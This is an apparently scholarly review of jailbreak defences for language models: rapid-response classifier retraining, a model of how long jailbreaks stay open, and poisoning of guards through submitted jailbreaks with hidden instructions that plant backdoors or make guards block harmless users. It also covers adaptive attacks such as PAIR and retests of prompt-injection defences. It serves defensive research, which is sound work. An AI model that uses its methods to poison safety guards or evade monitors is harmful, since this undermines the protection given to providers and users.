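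The researchers replaced the input classifier with one that reads the question and the answer together. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design with 695,000 queries and 2 in the new one with 226,000. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so this difference alone could be due to chance. A two-stage version of the new design that uses less compute had a similar rate, with 5 weaknesses in 569,000 queries, which makes a real improvement more likely.

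The final version also used the main model's internal activity to detect harmful exchanges. It flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. So the largest improvements came from redesigning the guards, which takes much longer than retraining them.

### Updating while the system runs

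Other researchers have tried to avoid the separate retraining step. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues keep a library of safe examples and add the relevant ones to the prompt when a query arrives. They found that a very small set of examples aimed at one jailbreak could make a model much more resistant to it. A provider could respond to a new jailbreak by adding examples to the library, which should be faster than retraining. However, each retrieved example makes the prompt longer.

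*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model against attacks as they happen. A small detector uses the model's internal activity to judge whether the model has just given a harmful answer. If so, the system stores the user's prompt with a refusal and fine-tunes the model's later layers on the stored pairs. It also trains on ordinary questions and answers so that the model doesn't start refusing everything. The detector reads an earlier layer, which this training doesn't change.

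The model needed fewer than ten examples to block an attack that hides harmful text in images. The defence cut the attack's success rate on the three models tested from 100% to between 0.6% and 1.8% over the whole test, and to zero in the second half. The models refused at most 0.4% of normal queries. In the test of another image attack, one model's refusal rate for normal queries rose from 0.2% to 2.3%.

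The system can learn even when it misses many attacks. On a Llama 3 model, it detected only 40% of the few-shot attacks, whose prompts were far longer than those in the detector's training data. The attack success rate still fell from 94.3% to 1.0%, because the detected attacks were enough to teach the model to refuse the rest.

These tests mostly repeated one attack, which is the easiest case for a defence that learns from repetition. Yu and colleagues also counted any answer that didn't open with a known refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. This crude measure favours a defence that trains the model to produce refusals. Attackers can also feed false examples to a system that learns automatically.

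### How quickly jailbreaks change

How much a detector needs to learn depends on how different new jailbreaks are from old ones. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

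The researchers prevented most of this fairly slow decline by retraining the detector each week on its own labels for the new prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels from people gave the same result, so after the first month the defender needed no new examples labelled by people.

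The method works because each week's jailbreaks resemble the previous week's closely enough for the old detector to recognise most of them. It would fail against a completely new kind of jailbreak. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, and they estimated much of the day-to-day use of jailbreaks from votes on a website where people shared them.

Piet and colleagues added a second check, active monitoring, to catch unfamiliar attacks. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, then tests whether the jailbreak also works with ten other harmful requests. A single use can be enough to identify a new jailbreak, whatever it looks like. Active monitoring missed more of the familiar attacks than the updated detector did, but it found some unusual ones that the detector had missed. Its false positive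 rate of about 1% is too high for automatic retraining, so they suggest using it to alert human analysts.

### Response times in practice

Training is a small part of the delay. In its 2025 report, Anthropic says that creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but deployment can take days. Overall, it estimates that adjusting its classifiers can often take 1 to 10 days, and that blocking attacks that require a new design can take weeks or months.

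In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after this one report the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, so it corresponds to Peng and colleagues' results on familiar attacks and is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks altered ones.

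The US government imposed export controls on the model on June 12, after learning of the report, and lifted them on June 30. Those 18 days included discussions with the government and a review of the evidence, so they aren't a clean measure of response time. Anthropic had suspended access for everyone, which stopped all further use of the bypass while the company worked on the fix but also took the model away from every legitimate user. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the bypass had given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

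Anthropic has since said that it is creating a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and that it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

Changing the rules themselves can be slower. To reduce false alarms on harmless biology, Anthropic spent several weeks consulting experts and rewriting the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Deciding what it should allow took far longer than training a classifier does.

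*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. The developer learns of jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a reward programme, and buys them on black markets when an amateur attacker could afford them. These methods can give it an example of a jailbreak before it catches anyone using it.

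### A model of the race

The earlier sketch of repeated attacks assumed that the defender notices every success. In practice it notices only some. Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak successfully r times a day, and the provider detects each use with probability p. It needs k detected uses to train the guard, and then L days to train, test and deploy it. On average, k detections take k/p uses, and another r·L uses happen during the delay, so

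uses before the patch ≈ k/p + r·L

The table takes 100 uses a day and a detection probability of 5%.

| Detections needed (k) | Days to deploy (L) | Uses before detection is complete | Uses during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 200 | 25 | 225 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 20 | 25 | 45 |

Learning from one example instead of ten prevents 180 uses of the jailbreak, and deploying in six hours instead of two days prevents 175. Once the guard can learn from one example, its sample efficiency can't improve further, and 200 of the remaining 220 uses come from the two-day delay. A ten-day delay would raise the total to 1,020. Deploying in under three hours, as soon as Anthropic's quoted training and evaluation times allow, would lower it to about 31.

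The number of examples needed (k) and the detection probability (p) matter only through the ratio k/p. Detecting half of all uses instead of 5% therefore helps as much as needing one example instead of ten. A provider with a sample-efficient guard may still respond slowly if its monitoring is poor.

Learning from one example helps most against a jailbreak that a small group keeps secret, because the provider would otherwise wait months for enough examples. If the group uses the jailbreak twice a day and deploying a fix takes two days, a guard that needs ten detections allows 204 uses over 102 days, while one that needs a single detection allows 24 over 12 days. When a jailbreak spreads quickly online, the provider soon has plenty of examples, so the deployment delay matters more.

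### How often the guard is out of date

In the model, each jailbreak works for k/(r·p) + L days, which is 2.2 days with 100 uses a day, 5% detection, one example and a two-day delay. If new jailbreaks appear at even intervals, attackers have a working one 22% of the time when the interval is 10 days and 73% of the time when it is 3 days. If jailbreaks appear at random at the same average rates, some work at the same time, so these shares fall to about 20% and 52%, but the total number of harmful uses stays the same.

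Anthropic expected in 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be available at most one day in every five to ten. In the model, jailbreaks that last 2.2 days meet this expectation if a new one appears no more often than every 11 to 22 days. If deploying a fix takes 10 days, new ones have to be at least 51 to 102 days apart. Meeting the expectation therefore depends heavily on how hard new jailbreaks are to find, and fast retraining can't make up for a weak guard.

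Evidence on the interval between new jailbreaks varies widely. Piet and colleagues' main source, a single website, yielded 76 distinct jailbreaks in about ten months of 2023, or roughly one every four days. A detector trained on the first month's jailbreaks still caught most of the later ones, so many must have been similar, and one update would often have covered several. Models at that time also had weaker safeguards.

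*AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) found that newer models differ greatly in their vulnerability to universal jailbreaks, which it defined as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Neither random search nor expert guidance produced one for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model has many universal jailbreaks, its provider gains little from patching one, because attackers can immediately use another.

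In the same study, Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in every other area tested.

### When one success is too many

Rapid response limits how often a jailbreak works. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm each use can do. If a jailbreak only produces insults or ordinary spam, reducing 400 uses to 45 removes almost nine-tenths of the harm. But 45 uses could still be too many if any one of them could cause a catastrophe.

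Suppose each successful use has an independent chance q of leading to one. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n uses is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, this probability is 98% for 400 uses and still 36% for 45. A defence that learns only from successful attacks can't prevent the first one, even if the provider detects every use, learns from one example and deploys the patch instantly.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend rapid response mainly where each failure does limited harm. Anthropic argued in a 2025 report that building a weapon would usually meet this condition, because someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A patch would interrupt that process. But if jailbreaks work for one day in every five to ten, someone working for six weeks would still have access for about four to eight days, which could be enough for dozens of questions.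 The argument therefore also depends on attackers struggling to find each new jailbreak, and on jailbreaks making the model's answers worse, as Anthropic reports they often do.

Clymer and colleagues set a stricter condition. Their hypothetical developer assumes that correcting a failure may take a month, so it has to show that the risk would stay acceptable for a month even if its safeguards suddenly stopped working. Faster patching shortens that period, but the developer still has to estimate how much harm could happen in that time.

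Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, published after Fable 5's return, allows a higher rating in the two cases where rapid response helps least. One is a jailbreak that produces a single sufficiently severe output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The other is a jailbreak with no near-term fix.

The 2025 report also leaves open the possibility that someone could quickly get a useful plan from the model and carry it out later without further help. Anthropic considered this less likely and provisionally excluded it from its main analysis. If it did happen, even a patch released within hours could be too late, because the attacker would already have the plan.

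## Feeding false examples to a fast-learning defence

A guard that learns to block a new jailbreak from one example can also learn something false from one. Rapid response takes its examples from attacks on the service, so attackers write much of its training data.

### How much one example counts

Suppose a provider has observed R jailbreaks of one kind, a language model turns them into S variants, and the guard's training set contains N samples in all. On average, each observed jailbreak accounts for this share of the training set:

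S / (R · N)

Peng and colleagues fixed the number of attempts to produce variants at 1,000 per strategy, so 25 real jailbreaks lead to 40 attempts each, while a single jailbreak leads to all 1,000. Each example therefore has more influence when a defence learns from fewer of them. An attacker who invents a new kind of jailbreak also supplies its first example, and a provider that responds to that example alone is learning entirely from the attacker. Pretraining has no comparable step that multiplies poisoned documents.

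### Eighteen poisoned submissions

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, built a rapid response system and tested how far an attacker could mislead it. The attacker can submit a few jailbreaks but can't change the harmless training data or any labels. Each submission has to be a real jailbreak, or the provider would not collect it. The attacker hides instructions in the submissions that get the model that writes variants to produce text the attacker chooses.

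The system started with 900 observed jailbreaks, 300 from each of three attack methods, and turned them into 3,000 synthetic ones, or about 3.3 each. The researchers added 3,000 harmless user queries and trained Llama Guard 4, a newer version of the guard that Peng and colleagues used, on the combined set of 6,000. An attacker who poisons 18 of the 900 observed jailbreaks gets at most about 60 samples, or 1%, into the training set. The number can be lower because the hidden instructions don't always work.

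Huang and colleagues write in their impact statement that one submission expands into hundreds of poisoned samples, but in this experiment it expanded into three or four. It could expand into hundreds if the provider had only a few examples of the strategy, as in Peng and colleagues' one-example tests. Huang and colleagues did not test that case, which would probably be worse for the defender.

### Blocking harmless users

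Such an attack can aim to make the guard block harmless messages. If the poisoned samples are ordinary multiple-choice questions labelled as jailbreaks, the guard learns to associate that format with attacks. With 1% poisoning, it blocked 100% of harmless multiple-choice questions, while an unpoisoned guard blocked almost none. It did the same to questions in a set of test subjects and to harder science questions from another test, so it had learned the format rather than the content.

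The attack also worked on subjects and names. The guard blocked 98% of harmless questions on professional law and 47% of those on school biology when the attack targeted those subjects. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions, compared with 4.7% for other subjects. When the attack targeted the name ChatGPT, the guard blocked 98% of harmless queries that mentioned it and 19% of those that mentioned its rival Claude. A company could use such an attack to make a provider's model useless for questions about a competitor.

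The evidence is less clear for blocking harmless queries in general. The paper's introduction reports a false positive rate of up to 88% at 1% poisoning, but its main results show 39% to 50% at 5% poisoning. Even the lower figures would make a guard unusable. A provider might respond by raising the guard's threshold for blocking, which would let more real jailbreaks through.

### Letting later attacks through

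The other aim is a backdoor that makes the guard pass harmful messages. This is harder because the attacker can add only samples labelled unsafe, which would normally make a guard stricter. In Huang and colleagues' omission attack, the attacker takes harmless queries that mention some concept, removes the concept, and gets the results into the training data labelled as jailbreaks. The guard then tends to pass harmful messages that contain the concept.

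With 1% poisoning and a concept related to AI image generators, the guard missed 96% of harmful requests. It missed 98% when the researchers referred to a similar tool that had not appeared in the poisoned data. With references to Harry Potter, it missed 87%, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned guard.

Most of these requests were plainly worded, so the model behind the guard would probably refuse them anyway. The results for actual jailbreaks matter more. The poisoned guard missed 55% of one kind when a language model had rewritten them around Harry Potter, although it had trained on jailbreaks of that kind in the same update. With a concept based on writing style, it missed none of the jailbreaks written in cipher, but 41% of them when the trigger was longer. These figures count only what the guard missed, not whether the rewritten jailbreaks still worked on the model behind it.

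### Why leaving something out might work

Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the guard learns to treat the concept as a sign of safety because it encounters the concept in harmless text but never in unsafe examples.

The concept's absence can't be the whole explanation, because jailbreaks rarely mention Harry Potter anyway, yet the unpoisoned guard caught 94% of harmful requests that did. The attack adds unsafe examples that look like ordinary harmless queries but leave out the concept. To separate these from real harmless queries, the guard has to rely on the remaining differences, one of which is whether the concept appears.

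But at most three of the harmless training conversations mentioned Harry Potter, which gave the guard very few examples from which to learn the difference. The researchers suppose that its earlier training on large amounts of text makes up for this. Measurements inside the guard partly fit this explanation. Adding the trigger to harmful prompts moved their representations in the guard's later layers towards those of harmless prompts, while adding random text of the same length did not. This shows that the concept matters, but not that removing it from the poisoned samples caused the effect. A useful comparison would be a guard poisoned with similar queries that had never contained the concept.

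### Spam filters and worm signatures

Researchers found both kinds of attack in much simpler learning systems two decades ago. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from a user's or an organisation's own email. It gives each word a raw spam score of

p_S / (p_S + p_H)

where p_S is the share of spam emails that contain the word and p_H is the share of legitimate emails that do. The attacker sends spam full of words that are likely to appear in legitimate email, and the filter correctly learns that these messages are spam.

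Suppose the filter has 5,000 emails of each type, and a word appears in 20 legitimate ones and no spam. The word's score rises from zero to 0.83 after 101 attack emails containing it. The same number of attack emails would move the score of a word that appears in 2,000 emails of each type only from 0.50 to 0.51. A few examples therefore affect features the filter has rarely seen the most, much as a rare trigger makes a backdoor easier to plant.

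The attack made SpamBayes misfile 36% of legitimate email when attack emails made up 1% of the training messages. Counting messages understates the attacker's effort, because at 2% the attack emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original email. A narrower version targeted one message the attacker expected, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack emails added to 5,000 others, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

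A similar contest arose over worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. Polygraph, a system from 2005, collected samples of a worm's network traffic and extracted a signature, a set of byte patterns that every sample shared. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how a worm could mislead Polygraph with correctly labelled samples. Each copy of the worm carries 400 patterns it doesn't need, which Polygraph includes in its signature. The worm then drops one of them so that the signature no longer matches, and drops another when Polygraph updates the signature.

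Their model shows what the extra samples cost. The worm tries addresses at random, and the defence monitors L of them. Between one sample and the next, each uninfected vulnerable computer has roughly a 1/L chance of infection, so after s samples the infected share is about

1 − e^(−s/L)

With 1,000 monitored addresses, a defence that needs five samples stops the worm after it has infected 0.5% of vulnerable computers. If the attack raises the number of samples needed to 400, the worm infects 33%, even though every new signature reaches all computers instantly in the model.

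This attack closely resembles the later omission attack. In both, the attacker submits real attacks, which are correctly labelled, and the defence learns from them a condition that the attacker controls. The worm removes something its signature requires, while the later attacker adds something the guard treats as safe. The attack on harmless users also has an early version, from Chung and Mok. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, an attacker first behaves suspiciously and then sends normal-looking traffic, so that a signature generator learns to block legitimate users.

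Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope even when 80% of the suspicious traffic was noise. But *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, showed that 50% was often too much if an attacker designed the noise. One fake message per worm message made all three of Polygraph's signature types useless in 44.4% of runs in one set of tests and 20% in another. With two fakes per worm message, the figures were 62.2% and 85%. A system's ability to handle random errors is therefore weak evidence that it can handle deliberate ones.

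A defender can exclude fakes by running each sample on a monitored server to see whether it breaks in. This is accurate but slow, and it doesn't stop Newsome and colleagues' attack, in which every sample is a real worm. Checking that a submitted jailbreak is harmful has the same weakness. A language model classified 97% of Huang and colleagues' poisoned submissions as harmful, compared with 90% of the clean ones.

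### Two defences tested against Rapid Poison

Huang and colleagues had a language model screen each submission for hidden instructions. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, about two of the 18 would get through, so an attacker would need to submit about 175 to get 18 past the screen. A provider might well notice that many, since they would be more than half of the 300 examples of that attack method.

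Screening takes only one extra model call per submission, so it barely slows the response. It discards 3.8% of clean examples, which matters little when there are 300. But a provider with only one example has a 3.8% chance of losing its only evidence of a new attack, unless a person reviews the flagged submission. Automatic cleaning of flagged submissions often deleted everything or left parts of the hidden instructions in place.

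They also replaced the variant-writing model with one that Meta had trained to resist hidden instructions. The false positive rate in the attack on professional law then fell from 98% to 0%. The replacement adds no waiting time, but a model chosen for its resistance may write worse variants. They tested the replacement on only one target, and both tests used fixed attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

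The attack on harmless users seems to depend mostly on controlling the model that writes the variants. When the researchers put the names of AI products into submissions without hidden instructions, the guard blocked only 6% to 9.5% of harmless queries mentioning those names. The omission attack depends less on that control, because it also worked when the researchers placed the poisoned samples directly in the training set.

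Huang and colleagues conclude that a rapid response system can't have fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to poisoning all at once. Their results don't establish this, because the resistant model stopped the attack they tried without slowing the system. The risk of poisoning also depends on the type of update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that an update that realigns a detector after its underlying model changes was far less exposed to poisoning than predicted.

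### What further checks cost

Huang and colleagues did not test other obvious countermeasures, such as checking the variants as well as the submissions. Their poisoned samples were mostly harmless text labelled unsafe, which a second model should often be able to spot. A few thousand extra model calls would add little delay, but the check might also discard real jailbreaks that look harmless because they are in code.

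The security company Sangfor already does something like this. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its guard, in which a model checks that each synthetic sample labelled harmful is actually harmful. Staff also confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples of it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Sangfor designed the system to keep up with new threats, not to resist poisoning, but these figures give some idea of how long vetting takes.

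Collecting 30 examples could take much longer than a day. If a small group uses a jailbreak twice a day and the provider detects 5% of uses, one detection takes 10 days on average and 30 take 300. Ming and colleagues avoid much of this wait by also taking examples from their own testers, research papers and security forums. These sources may be easier to vet than anonymous users, but they may not include a jailbreak that attackers keep secret.

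Providers could also limit the weight of any one submission. This would not have stopped Huang and colleagues' attack, because each submission already produced only three or four samples. A limit per person might have, if attackers couldn't easily open many accounts. Such a limit would protect a provider most, but also slow its learning most, when it has only one or two examples. Peng and colleagues' guard owed much of its improvement to synthetic variants, so a strict limit could lose much of the benefit of rapid response until more people reported the jailbreak.

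### Testing an update before release

Nelson and colleagues tested each email's effect before letting the filter learn from it. They trained small filters with and without the email and compared the filters' errors on 50 other messages. The test caught every email in the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it failed against the narrow attack, which affected only a future message that wasn't among the 50.

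Testing a retrained guard on held-out harmless traffic would probably have the same strength and weakness. A guard that blocks 39% of ordinary queries would fail the test immediately. But if one harmless message in 1,000 mentions ChatGPT, blocking 98% of those messages raises the overall false positive rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Updates made without false examples can cause larger changes than that, as Anthropic's did on biology questions.

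A better test would run the old and new guards on the same past traffic and examine the messages that only the new one blocks. In a million harmless messages, about 980 would be newly blocked, all mentioning ChatGPT. Anthropic estimates that evaluating a classifier takes one to two hours, which suggests that this test need not take long. But the test would not reveal the omission backdoor, because that causes no false positives and appears only when a harmful message contains the concept. A routine accuracy test would not have revealed it either, because Huang and colleagues' guards reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out jailbreaks from each attack method.

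Delaying deployment gives the provider time to look for such problems, for instance by running the new guard on live traffic without letting it block anything. The jailbreak keeps working in the meantime, though, and delay does little against a patient attacker. Polygraph proposed learning what normal traffic looks like from old records, but Newsome and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant misleading traffic long before releasing a worm.

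A provider could avoid some of the delay by blocking the exact text of a new jailbreak immediately and releasing the retrained guard only after checking it. Because the filter matches only that text, a poisoned example has almost no effect on other messages, but attackers can evade the filter by changing a few words.

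## Attackers who adapt to a particular defence

An attacker can also search for an input that gets past a guard without tampering with the guard's training data. The number of queries then matters most, since each failed attempt takes time and gives the provider a chance to notice. Query efficiency is how few queries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, and it is the attacker's version of sample efficiency. Each reply is an example of how the target behaves, and a better attacker learns more from each one.

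### From 256,000 queries to twenty

GCG, an automated attack from 2023, uses a model's gradients to improve a short string of text that the attacker adds to a harmful request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total.

Later that year, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, in which one language model writes a jailbreak and uses the target model's reply to improve it. PAIR often succeeded within twenty queries and didn't need the target's weights, though it was much less effective against Llama 2 and the first two Claude models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR is more than 250 times as query-efficient as attacks such as GCG. If GCG takes 256,000 queries and PAIR takes twenty, the improvement would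 be 12,800-fold.

PAIR saves queries partly by moving work to the attacker's own model, where the provider can't see it. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore counted calls to both the target and the attacker's model when they compared 11 attacks on five models. The attack that needed the fewest queries to the target averaged 3.9, but it called its own model many more times. They then built an attack that makes few calls to either model. On GPT-5, it succeeded for 85% of requests within 20 queries, with about seven calls to the attacker's model per request.

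The ranking of attacks depended on how many queries were allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, a relative of PAIR, succeeded for 60.5% of requests within five queries, compared with 43.5% for an attack that only sends random variations. Within 100 queries, the random attack succeeded for 96.0% and TAP for 91.5%.

Large budgets also magnify the judge's errors. If the judge miscounts 1% of failures as successes, an attack that never works would score 63% after 100 queries.

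*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit to successes that took more steps. Extra attempts often add little. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), ten attempts per request reached 100% success on one small model and 96% on Llama 3.1 70B, and doubling the number of attempts hardly helped. More robust models took more attempts to jailbreak.

### Twelve defences tested again

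In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other text that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

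All the attacks followed the same loop: propose inputs, score the target's responses, and use the best inputs to write new ones. The researchers ran this loop with gradients, with reinforcement learning, with a language model that rewrote earlier attempts, and with people. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five tries for each case, and the rewriting search had up to 800 queries.

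Attack success rose above 90% for most of the defences. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, compared with a reported 2% on a standard test. They succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against known jailbreaks.

The table shows results for prompt injection against an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median includes only the cases where the search succeeded.

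| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
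| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The detectors slowed the search. PIGuard raised the median from 13 queries to 46 and stopped the attack altogether in 29% of cases. But the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks, so some of this protection probably came from blocking harmless text. Across all models and defences, the median ranged from 13 to 110 queries, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

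More than 500 people also attacked the systems, for $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

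### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

With no added defence, the fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have shown a 0% attack success rate on the fixed test.

Designers also tend to train or tune a defence on known attacks and test it on similar ones, while an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that the training didn't cover.

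Attackers can sometimes adapt to a defence without knowing how it works. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases with no information about the defence and 95% with a full description. Most of its success came from trying inputs and learning from the responses.

Those responses may be hard to get in practice. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the detectors, their search received each detector's confidence score. Someone who emails hidden instructions to a stranger's agent may get no response at all, and would have to test attacks on their own copy of the system. The researchers deliberately gave attackers generous resources to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources an attacker would need.

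### A defence that held up better

A defence can do well against attackers trained to beat it. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested such a defence on five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

Activation consistency training starts with pairs of prompts. One is a plain harmful request and the other is a jailbreak that disguises the same request. Both end with the same few tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. The training adjusts the model until its internal activity at these tokens, after the disguised request, matches the original model's activity after the plain one. If h[ℓ, t] is the activity in layer ℓ at token t, it minimises the sum over all layers and shared tokens of

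‖h_new(disguised)[ℓ, t] − h_original(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²

The original model normally refuses the plain request, so the new one should refuse the disguised version too, without anyone having to write refusals. The defender used about 100 pairs for each model, plus 100 harmless prompts to limit side effects.

The attacker was a model with 7 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues trained a new copy of it for each target, defended or undefended, by reinforcement learning on 15 harmful requests, which took about 1,800 queries. Each copy then had 40 tries at each of those requests and at each of 85 others it had not trained on. The table gives attack success rates.

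| Target | Fixed attacks, no defence | Trained attacker, no defence | Fixed attacks, defended | Trained attacker, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 94% | 4.5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 100% | 2.4% | 14% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 97% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 88% | 11.2% | 33% |

The jump in success rate from 12.2% to 94% on the undefended GPT-OSS-20B comes partly from extra tries rather than adaptation. The fixed test seems to have used one prompt per request, and 40 independent tries with a 12.2% chance each would succeed at least once 99% of the time. Real tries are not independent, because some requests are much harder than others, so repeated tries would help less than this calculation suggests.

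The trained attacker's 1% success rate against the defended model is not an upper limit on what an adaptive attacker could achieve, because a capable attacker could have reused the fixed attacks, which reached 4.5%. The difference between the two rates may be due to chance.

Even so, about 100 pairs gave most of these models strong protection against an attacker with many more queries. The same pairs worked less well when the researchers trained the model to reproduce the original model's whole answer to the plain request. On Qwen3-8B, the trained attacker then succeeded on 30% of requests instead of none.

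Shah and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in when the model decides to refuse. They replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning that favoured answering the harmful request. The models with matched activity still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on whole answers often complied. Matching activity before the reasoning starts therefore seems to make refusal depend less on the reasoning.

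The defence lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 83.1% to 75.2%, and the other models' scores by between about three and six points. It also offers little protection once attackers have the weights. The researchers found a direction in Qwen3-8B's internal activity that accounted for much of the defence's effect, and subtracting it made the model comply with most jailbreaks again.

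The method did much worse against prompt injection. On Gemma, it reduced the success rate of fixed injections on three tests from 24–77% to 3.5% or less, but an attacker trained against the defended model succeeded at least 96% of the time (one table in the paper gives 96.3%, another 100%). On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker succeeded 37% of the time. These attackers trained on about 19,200 queries, more than ten times as many as the jailbreak attackers. Perhaps the defence against jailbreaks would also have weakened if attackers had trained on more queries.

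### Reusing an attack on a new target

An attacker can save queries by starting with an attack that worked elsewhere. He et al. tried three sets of unmodified jailbreak templates, written in 2023 and 2024, on all five of their target models. The eight templates in the CodeAttack set succeeded for 83.5% to 96% of requests, depending on the model. The eight in the DeepInception set succeeded for 0% to 56.5%.

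All three sets together take 21 queries per request, so an attacker loses little by trying them before starting a search. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single CodeAttack template worked for 62% of requests on the first query, while PAIR still had a lower success rate after ten queries.

An attacker trained against one target may transfer less well to others. Shah and colleagues found that their trained attackers did not transfer easily to frontier models, probably because each had learned the weaknesses of one small model. General strategies may transfer better than exact wording. Nasr and colleagues noticed only new versions of known strategies among the attacks their search found. If that is typical, attackers facing a new defence can usually start from a known strategy.

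### Bans and rate limits

He and colleagues point out that repeated attacks can lead to rate limits, warnings and account suspensions, but they don't measure the effect. A simple model gives an idea of it. Suppose the provider detects each query in a search with probability b and immediately closes the account. An attacker completes Q queries on one account with probability

(1 − b)^Q

If b is 5%, this is 51% for 13 queries, 36% for 20 and 0.4% for 110. But a banned attacker keeps what it has learned and can continue the search from a new account. A search of Q queries loses b·Q accounts on average, which is one account for 20 queries, 40 for 800 and 90 for the 1,800 queries that trained Shah and colleagues' attacker. Bans therefore work mainly by making a search more expensive, and they add very little expense if new accounts are free.

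Rate limits slow down attacks that need many queries. At a limit of 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 800 queries takes eight days, while one that needs 20 finishes on the first day. The longer attack gives the provider more time to notice the search and retrain its guard on the failed attempts.

Both measures work best against crude searches, and they give an advantage to attackers who search elsewhere. Someone who can download the target, or a similar model with the same defence, can run thousands of queries in private and send the provider only the final attack. Its success then depends on how well it transfers to the provider's system.

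### Why robustness can take more examples

Defences might fail because designers test them badly, or because resisting an adaptive attacker is inherently harder to learn. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves, for a simple model of classification, that such resistance can be inherently harder to learn.

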